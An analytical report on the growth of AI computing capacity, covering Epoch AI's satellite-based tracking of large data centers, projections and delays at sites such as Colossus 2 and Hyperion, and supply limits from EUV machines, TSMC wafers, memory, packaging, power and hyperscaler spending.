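OpenAI's growth shows the difference between measuring growth in capacity added and in doublings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's computing capacity was about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore added 0.28 million H100e in 2024 and 1.36 million in 2025, but its capacity doubled a similar number of times in each year, 1.9 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. If it added another 1.36 million H100e in 2026, that would be only 0.8 of a doubling. To repeat the four doublings of 2024 and 2025, it would need around 29 million H100e by the end of 2027, which is more than all the AI chips the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

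Absolute amounts are still the right measure for some purposes. A company with twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users, or run twice as many experiments of the same size at once. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell systems sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per second from a large open model called Kimi K2.6, with the lower figure for requests that contain very long texts. That output grows in proportion to the number of chips, so chip counts are the right basis for estimating how many copies of a given model could run in 2030. If sales stayed flat, about four times as many copies could run in 2030 as in 2025, which corresponds to two doublings of the stock.

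## What is under construction, and how reliable are the plans?

Construction sites are better evidence than past growth in chip sales of whether AI computing power will keep doubling over the next two years or so, because a large data center usually takes more than a year to build and is easy to see in satellite images. The most detailed public record is a database that Epoch AI started in November 2025 with 13 data centers in the United States. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

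On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites now in the database have 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment (IT power), or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Most of the missing compute is probably in smaller data centers, because Epoch looks for the largest ones first.

### Estimating chips from satellite images

From above, an AI data center looks different from a warehouse because it has large cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch's analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then use a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the analysts can estimate the site's IT power from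 its cooling capacity. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier, divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, and convert the resulting number of chips to H100e.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

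Permits list the number of generators and sometimes include blueprints, and a few companies disclose how many chips they have installed. But companies change their plans after filing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as an independent check.

Images can also mislead, because a finished building may not be running yet. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the operating capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 0.6 GW, assuming that four buildings were running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said 0.2 GW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI has since corrected its estimate to 0.3 GW.

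### The record for the largest site

In September 2024 the largest AI data center was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, with 100,000 H100e. Sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta then held the record in turn, until SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, reached about 1.1 million H100e in mid-June 2026.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records up to May 2026 and found that they grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. There were only about ten records, and each is an estimate. When Epoch repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added, 90% of the results were between 2.3 and 5.1. The central estimate of 3.3 is higher than the 2.5 a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for 2019 to 2025.

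Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI now puts it at 1.48 million H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. Abilene is second, with 1.02 million H100e. Epoch's trend line, extended to early December 2026, almost exactly matches Colossus 2's current size.

The record for IT power at a single site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Together, the two rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites has risen about 43% a year, close to the long-run trend of 40%.

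### The largest sites still to open

Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The table compares its June 2026 projections with newer ones from its *Colossus 2*, *Goodnight*, *QTS Cedar Rapids* and *Meta Hyperion*.

| Site | Likely users | Construction began | June 2026 projection | Newest projection | IT power by then |
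|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | February 2025 | 1.1 million H100e, July 2026 | 1.8 million, February 2027 | 1.5 GW |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google DeepMind | May 2025 | 2.0 million, October 2027 | 2.0 million, October 2027 | 1.0 GW |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta | January 2025 | 3.5 million, November 2027 | 2.3 million, November 2027 | 1.1 GW |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | December 2024 | 3.7 million, January 2028 | 4.1 million, January 2028 | 1.6 GW |

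On these dates, Colossus 2 keeps the record until October 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives a still larger figure, 5.1 million H100e, for the last quarter of 2028. It is less certain who the users are at some sites than at others. Google confirmed to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, that it is developing Goodnight with the builder Crusoe, but Epoch marks Meta's connection to Cedar Rapids as speculative.

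The projected computing power of the Cedar Rapids data center fell by more than a third on October 30, 2026, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists no change in the site's electrical power. The projection fell because Epoch now expects the site to use 202,000 of Nvidia's B300s and fewer of the newer Rubin chips. Epoch expects the first phase to provide 510,000 H100e from 448 MW, which matches the computing power of 202,000 B300s. The second phase would add 1.74 million H100e from another 685 MW, more than twice as much computing per watt.

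The projection for Hyperion depends on the same improvement. It implies about 2,500 H100e per megawatt, while Colossus 2 now has about 1,200. If Meta filled Hyperion with chips no more efficient than those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 1.9 million H100e, less than half the projected amount. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will.

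### How long a site takes to build

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch. Epoch usually assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both before counting the building as running.

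Reaching 1 GW of total power takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, including projections for unfinished sites. The one-year figure was SpaceXAI's plan for Colossus 2. The company began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had 946 MW of IT power about 15 months later. At Abilene, the first building took 16 months and all eight took about 29, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Hyperion's first phase will take three years if it opens on schedule.

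Abilene is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building program with Oracle and SoftBank. The program relies on power plants at several of its sites to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Even so, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that competitors were building faster and more cheaply.

### Do the plans keep up with the trend?

If the largest site's computing power doubled every seven months from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, it would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028. The largest site on Epoch's June list for that date was Hyperion, with 3.7 million, or 57% as much.

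Part of the gap arises because Colossus 2 was above the trend when it reached 1.1 million, so projecting growth at the trend rate from there gives too high a figure for 2028. Epoch's fitted line reaches about 5.3 million in January 2028, and doubling Colossus 2's current size every seven months gives the same figure. The newest projection for Hyperion, 4.1 million, is 22% below that, which puts it two and a half months behind the trend. Epoch described the projected openings of Cedar Rapids and Hyperion as a return to trend.

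The shortfall in power is larger. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.1 GW in January 2028, nearly twice Hyperion's planned 1.6 GW. So the compute record can stay near its trend only if much more efficient chips arrive on time.

A site missing from Epoch's list is unlikely to close the gap by January 2028. That is 13 months away, and Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects on record, took at least that long to reach 1 GW. To close the gap in time, a site would almost certainly have to be under construction already. Epoch believes it has found most record-size sites through 2028, but says it may have missed a large one outside the United States.

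The list is much weaker evidence about the end of 2028, because a company could start building in early 2027 and still finish by then. If the trend continues, the largest site would have about 16 million H100e at the end of 2028, three times the 5.1 million projected for New Mexico. Even if the largest site falls behind this trend, growth in the world's total compute need not slow, because companies can spread their chips over more sites.

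### From an announcement to running chips

Companies often announce capacity years before they run any chips on it. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and, according to a spring 2026 memo that Bloomberg obtained, planned to have 30 GW by 2030. To reach that target by the end of 2030, OpenAI would need to multiply its capacity by about 1.7 each year. That is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity roughly tripled each year, but the 28 GW it would add is close to Epoch's higher estimate of the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025.

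Some of that capacity is already under contract. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its US goal of 10 GW, years ahead of its 2029 target. That total included 3 GW contracted in the previous 90 days, so it was not all running, although the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* could give that impression.

Stargate's seven US sites, which probably account for much of the contracted amount, had over 9 GW of planned capacity that April and about 0.3 GW in operation. Construction had started at most of them, but in Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch could see only cleared land where the data center might go. Abilene has since reached about 1.2 GW, roughly an eighth of the planned total for the seven sites. Oracle had confirmed delivery of six buildings there by September, and Epoch bases its estimate for the last two on the pace of earlier ones. In August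 OpenAI leased another campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At 10 GW, it would have slightly more capacity than all seven Stargate sites combined.

Deals like these are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast of what a company will build by the stated date. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, for example, depends on OpenAI adding capacity one gigawatt at a time, and OpenAI can build less if its revenue disappoints. The bound applies only to a particular deal, though, and OpenAI's total commitments have kept rising as it has signed new deals.

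Outside the United States, even more of the planned capacity exists only as announcements. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It warns that multi-gigawatt projects there may be less likely to go ahead than those in the US or Europe. The UAE has 5 GW of this planned capacity, yet in June Epoch expected the Stargate site there to have only 250,000 H100e by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028.

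### Delays and cancellations in 2026

Tangermann cites reports by Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that roughly half of the data centers due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation, partly because electrical equipment is scarce. That figure combines sites that will open a few months late with sites that will never open.

For a more precise check, we can use Epoch's November 2025 forecasts of when five sites would each pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling. The outcomes in the next table are calculated from Epoch's later estimates of IT power, with its usual allowances for cooling and other overheads.

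| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | About March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW in December 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in December 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

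Of the five sites, three reached 1 GW roughly two to four months late, and two still haven't reached it. Epoch's dates for the largest sites can be wrong by three months in either direction, so one late site would mean little, but five are harder to explain by chance. Epoch may have overestimated the size of the Fayetteville site, which it had called borderline from the start.

Construction has also fallen behind the June projections. Epoch expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e in June, but the site didn't reach that level until October. Prometheus was due to have a million H100e by October and has 770,000, barely more than in May. Epoch moved its estimated opening date for Goodnight's first building from June to December 2026 but left the date for the whole site at October 2027. To meet that date, the builders would have to make up the lost time on the remaining buildings.

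Some projects have opened on or close to schedule. Epoch judged that SpaceXAI completed its mid-2026 expansion of Colossus 2 on time, and the site passed 1.4 million H100e before the end of the year, as Epoch had forecast in November 2025. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened its first phase in April 2026, about a month after the forecast date.

Outright cancellations are harder to find among the largest sites. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW project. OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of energy costs and abandoned one in Norway.

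On this evidence, delays of several months are much more common than cancellations at the largest sites. Such delays still matter for forecasts with fixed dates, because when capacity doubles every seven months, a four-month delay leaves it about a third below plan on any given date.

### What Epoch can see in China

Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch covered in September were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources, so the count is poor evidence of how much China is building. Epoch has studied one of the Chinese sites in detail, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It estimated that Horinger had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which was then 1.1 million H100e. Colossus 2 has grown since that estimate, so the share is now between 5% and 6%.

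Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. It provides only about 40% as much computing power per watt as Colossus 2, partly because Huawei's Ascend chips are less efficient. The first building started running 20 months after land clearing began in October 2023, not much longer than the 16 months at Abilene, but the whole site took almost three years to reach 170 MW.

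Horinger is smaller than Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, which Epoch's June data put at 130,000 H100e. Epoch's estimates for Chinese sites can change a lot when it learns more about their chips. In early November it cut its figure for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but hardly changed its estimate of the site's power.

National totals show a similar difference in efficiency. Europe 2031, using Epoch's data, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about 3% of what it projects for Hyperion at that time.

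## Can chip factories and power supplies keep up?

Whether the planned sites fill up on time depends on suppliers ranging from chip equipment makers to electric utilities. Europe 2031 expects supply limits to slow the growth of AI computing but not stop it. It forecasts that the capacity of the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031, while the yearly growth factor falls from about 2.2 to 1.25. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips.

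According to an earlier draft, Europe 2031 took its 2030 figure of 300 GW from a then-unpublished forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It extended that figure by a year with a logistic curve, in which growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling. The growth factor of 1.25 therefore comes more from the shape of the curve than from evidence about 2031. The 300 GW figure is almost a third lower than the 435 GW that the AI Futures Project forecast for 2030 in April 2025.

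If chips keep getting 30% to 40% more efficient each year, computing power would still grow about 1.7 times in the year when electrical power grows 1.25 times.

### Lithography machines

A chip factory builds chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. To print a layer, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

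The usual estimate of how much AI capacity these machines allow comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers, mostly memory, bring the total to around 2 million.

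A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year (75 × 8,760 × 0.9). Producing a gigawatt of chips in a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

When Patel spoke, chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700 in 2030. If all 700 made only AI chips, they could supply 200 GW of new capacity a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week, which is about a quarter of that 200 GW over a year. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants 100 GW a year for data centers in space. Together, they would need more than all 700 machines could supply.

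Europe 2031 assumes 700 machines by 2031 and estimates that they could produce a total of 780 to 870 GW from 2026 through 2031, while Patel's 200 GW is for a single year. If the number of machines rises in a straight line to 700 from a starting point of 250 to 300, it averages 475 to 500. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, six years of output comes to 814 to 857 GW, which is within Europe 2031's range.

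If half of their output went to AI, EUV machines could supply 390 to 430 GW. That is enough for the forecast of 373 GW, which requires 343 GW of new capacity on top of the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026, or 373 GW if owners also replace all the old chips. Without replacement, AI chips would take 39% to 44% of all EUV output over the six years.

ASML's plans are close to what Patel assumed. In July 2026, ASML said it could make around 65 of its standard EUV machines that year, planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). If production then stayed at 110 a year, chipmakers would have 730 to 780 machines at the end of 2030,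 slightly more than Patel's 700. In October, ASML said even this expansion would not meet demand, and some customers were already asking about machines for 2030.

The assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour matters much more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and the next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Factories don't reach these speeds on every layer because finer patterns often need more light. Many installed machines are also older and slower. Patel left future improvements out of his calculation to keep it simple. The next table shows how the yearly output of 700 machines depends on their speed and on the share that goes to AI, with his other assumptions unchanged.

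| Wafers per hour | Machines per GW a year | All output to AI | Half to AI | 30% to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.5 | 200 GW | 100 GW | 60 GW |
| 150 | 1.75 | 400 GW | 200 GW | 120 GW |
| 230 | 1.1 | 610 GW | 310 GW | 180 GW |

Patel's ceiling is probably too low for 2030, because chipmakers can also buy upgrades that speed up the machines they already have. The size of the gap depends on how fast factories actually run, which chipmakers don't publish.

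AI's share of EUV passes could turn out lower than Europe 2031 assumes. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At Patel's speed, a 30% share would yield 230 to 260 GW over the six years, well short of the 343 GW the forecast requires.

Enverus expects AI chip production of 25 GW in 2030 (range 18 to 35 GW), which looks far lower than Patel's figures. Part of the gap may arise because Enverus seems to count little more than the power the chips themselves draw. It puts 2023 production at 1.2 GW. By Epoch AI's count, companies sold about 1.3 million H100e that year, which would draw 0.9 GW if each used an H100's 700 watts. A whole data center draws two to two and a half times as much as its chips, so 25 GW of chips would need 50 to 62 GW of data centers. If making those chips takes 30% of the machines'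 output, the full output would supply roughly 170 to 210 GW of data centers a year, close to Patel's 200.

### Factories for advanced chips

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. In 2026 nearly all the main AI chip designs are moving to its 3-nanometer process, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of this process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Most of the rest goes to smartphones and ordinary processors.

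They estimate that smartphone makers will get 437,000 wafers in 2026. AI leaves only about 40% of wafers for all other uses, including smartphones, so AI must be getting at least 600,000. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 11 GW. This excludes Blackwell chips, which still outsell Rubin chips in 2026, because TSMC makes them with an older process.

Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt agrees with his colleagues' figures. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the smartphone wafers, about 109,000, would make 0.7 million additional Rubin chips. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 chips, and a gigawatt would give each chip about 2,800 watts. This is plausible, since the previous generation's GB200 needs about 2,100 watts, including its share of the server and network. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so an error in its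 data would affect both.

Taking wafers from phones can't sustain growth for long. Raising AI's share of the output from 60% to 86% gives it about 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity, but going from 86% to 100% would give it only 1.16 times as many. After 2027, most of the growth has to come from new factories or from TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process.

Chip factories take two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. TSMC was also late to start expanding. Chiam and colleagues point out that its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. TSMC has machines to install but not enough space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house them.

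TSMC is now expanding much faster. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports nearly 20 chip and packaging plants in development, and TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. The company plans to open a 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and another a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Its second Arizona factory should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Most of this new capacity will reach data centers in 2028 or later.

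For now the chip shortage is severe. Mint reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked at the groundbreaking for the company's fifth factory in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share with customers. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, asked him for more on stage a few minutes later.

A new competitor won't help soon. Musk aims to produce a test chip at his planned Terafab factory in mid-2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, but he admits that the schedule is very uncertain. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanrooms in a year or two but doubts that he could develop a manufacturing process quickly, because so much of the know-how is inside TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

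Chip designers could also go back to older factories, which need little or no EUV. Nvidia's A100, made with a 7-nanometer process, does 16-bit arithmetic about a third as fast as an early Blackwell chip. Patel argues that the real gap is much larger, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. He notes that Blackwell can be 20 times faster than Hopper at serving some models, although its arithmetic is only two or three times faster. But TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell with nearly the same process, so most of that difference comes from design and networking. Nvidia could use some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometer chip. Companies might therefore turn to older factories if the shortage lasted, though doing so would be expensive.

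### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from its memory. Designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips (DRAM) with very wide connections. A single stack of the latest type, HBM4, delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would deliver at most about 0.13 terabytes a second, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

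Making memory this fast uses a lot of factory capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. Each generation of chips also needs more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, would have about four times as much as Rubin.

The memory shortage began with a slump in 2023, when memory makers lost money and stopped building factories. Patel says they started again only after prices rose. Because a new factory takes about two years to build, he expects little relief before late 2027 or 2028. By early 2026 DRAM prices had about tripled, and memory accounted for around 30% of big technology companies' capital spending. Memory makers are now buying equipment quickly, and ASML expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% in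 2026.

Weak demand for phones and computers frees only a limited amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of these devices fell by a quarter, the ordinary memory they no longer needed would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in AI chips. Because HBM needs three to four times the wafer area for the same capacity, those wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about 20% to 27% of that demand, and factories would need new equipment first. Chiam and colleagues expect sales to fall by only 10% to 15%.

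Memory makers also had less reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM in 2026, because the two had become about equally profitable. To get more HBM, AI companies will have to outbid the makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers.

### Packaging

Packaging joins the processors and memory stacks into one unit. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon with wiring fine enough to connect them. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips more than anything else in 2023, and forecasters disagree about how much it still does.

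Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced chip packaging, at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The research firm TrendForce had expected capacity to grow by just over 60% by 2027 and the shortage to ease only slightly, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Chiam and colleagues think the packaging shortage is already easing, but Enverus calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck.

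If TSMC comes near its target, packaging capacity will about double in a year, probably growing faster than the supply of 3-nanometer wafers or HBM. Packaging is also easier to expand. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor, and Intel offers an alternative that some Google and Amazon chips use. As Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC has no reason to build more packaging lines than its supply of wafers can fill.

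The doubling could still be delayed. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Each test machine also handles fewer chips, because Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC may raise its CoWoS prices by as much as 20%, which suggests it doesn't expect spare capacity soon.

### Electricity and cooling

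A finished chip needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. In a 2024 report on whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It projected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would take 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts during training. More efficient chips, shorter number formats and longer runs would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

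Epoch estimated that single campuses could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. For training across several sites, it assumed that US data center capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 to 90 GW, with about 30 GW for AI. A company that had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of it into one training run could use 8 GW, though the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW. Chip factories might supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for training, enough for a larger run than the power would allow.

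Power for AI has since grown much faster than Epoch assumed. Epoch put AI data centers in North America at 3 GW at the end of 2023 and expected them to grow roughly tenfold, to about 30 GW, by 2030. Patel estimates that companies are adding about 20 GW in the United States in 2026. Together with what was already running, that probably takes the country past 30 GW about four years earlier than Epoch expected.

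Developers have got around slow grid connections partly by generating their own power. A grid connection can require a new substation or power line, and the utility has to find enough generation for the site. An on-site gas plant avoids much of this wait, but turbines have long waiting lists too. Google is paying deposits for turbines it will receive in 2028 and 2029, according to Patel, and buyers who reserved turbines early have been able to charge others extra for them. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a large gas or solar expansion would take three to five years from the decision to build. By 2030, power equipment would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, so a buyer who can afford the chips can probably afford the equipment too, though suppliers still have to be able to deliver it.

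Cooling uses part of a site's power. Epoch's 2024 report assumed that an AI data center draws about 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling and electrical losses. Other data centers draw about 1.5 times as much as their computing equipment. On Epoch's assumption, even perfect cooling would free at most about a sixth of an AI site's power for more chips. Shortages of cooling equipment can delay a site, but they have received much less attention in 2026 than shortages of chips, memory and power.

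In its latest outlook, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers of all kinds will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that use by AI data centers will triple. It also says that bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment.

The IEA's projection of 950 terawatt-hours a year for all data centers, an average of 108 GW, is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's 300 GW of AI capacity. Epoch's 2024 sources suggested that data centers use 40% to 60% of their rated power on average, so 300 GW of AI capacity would use 120 to 180 GW on average, more than the IEA expects for all data centers. If AI capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.2 each year, it will triple in about 17 months, so the IEA's projection requires a sharp slowdown well before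 2030. The projection looks too low unless power or money runs short soon.

### Which limit comes first?

Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis think chips and memory now limit growth more than power does. TSMC's checks on its customers give some support for this. The company studies their building plans, finances and power supply before it expands, and has sent teams to the United States to check on construction and electricity. In October 2026, after these checks, it said that demand still exceeded supply. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, but ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) reports that the company avoided a direct answer on whether the wafer shortage would worsen.

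TSMC sells the chips, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong. Google's behavior is better evidence. Patel says Google has had to install Nvidia chips because it can't get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centers, even though the TPUs would suit it better. This would not happen if Google were short only of power.

There is also evidence for the other view. ServerNews reports that by June 2026 builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open that year. Since large sites usually take more than a year to build, most of the others will open late. Patel himself says building delays have kept several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised. When describing the shortage in June, Wei listed power alongside chips, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*).

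Patel says some AI companies have paid up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Rising rental prices show a shortage of chips in operation, but that shortage could come from too few chips or too few powered buildings.

The evidence suggests that the supply of chips and memory will limit the world's total computing power in 2026 and 2027, because buyers would take more of both if they could. Problems with power and construction will determine which sites open late. The main limit after 2028 is much less clear, because new chip and memory factories will be open by then and each year's chips will need more electricity than the previous year's.

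Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the output of EUV machines but not against the supply of electricity. It expects a little under 70% of the 373 GW, or about 257 GW, to be in the United States. The country generated an average of 477 GW in 2023. Even if the data centers used only half their rated power, the US would need new generation equal to about a quarter of the 2023 average within a few years. EUV machines could probably support the forecast if AI gets more than 40% of their output, but nobody has yet shown that power companies can supply enough electricity.

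## Who pays, and for how long?

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) own most of the world's AI chips and pay for most of the new ones. Until recently, the cash from their existing businesses covered the cost. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending exceeded this cash for the first time since at least 2011 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Further growth in this spending therefore depends on how much lenders and shareholders will contribute, and eventually on how much customers will pay for AI.

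### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft $170 billion, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) puts Alphabet's spending at $195 billion to $205 billion, and Meta (2026) expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). These figures total about $785 billion, using the midpoint of each range. In January, analysts had expected only $485 billion. Some of the money isn't for AI, but the companies don't consistently report AI spending separately.

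Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five companies grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and the first quarter of 2026. Growth has since sped up. The companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, although part of the increase paid for more expensive memory rather than more chips.

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX also plans to invest heavily, with $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than any hyperscaler plans to spend in 2026.

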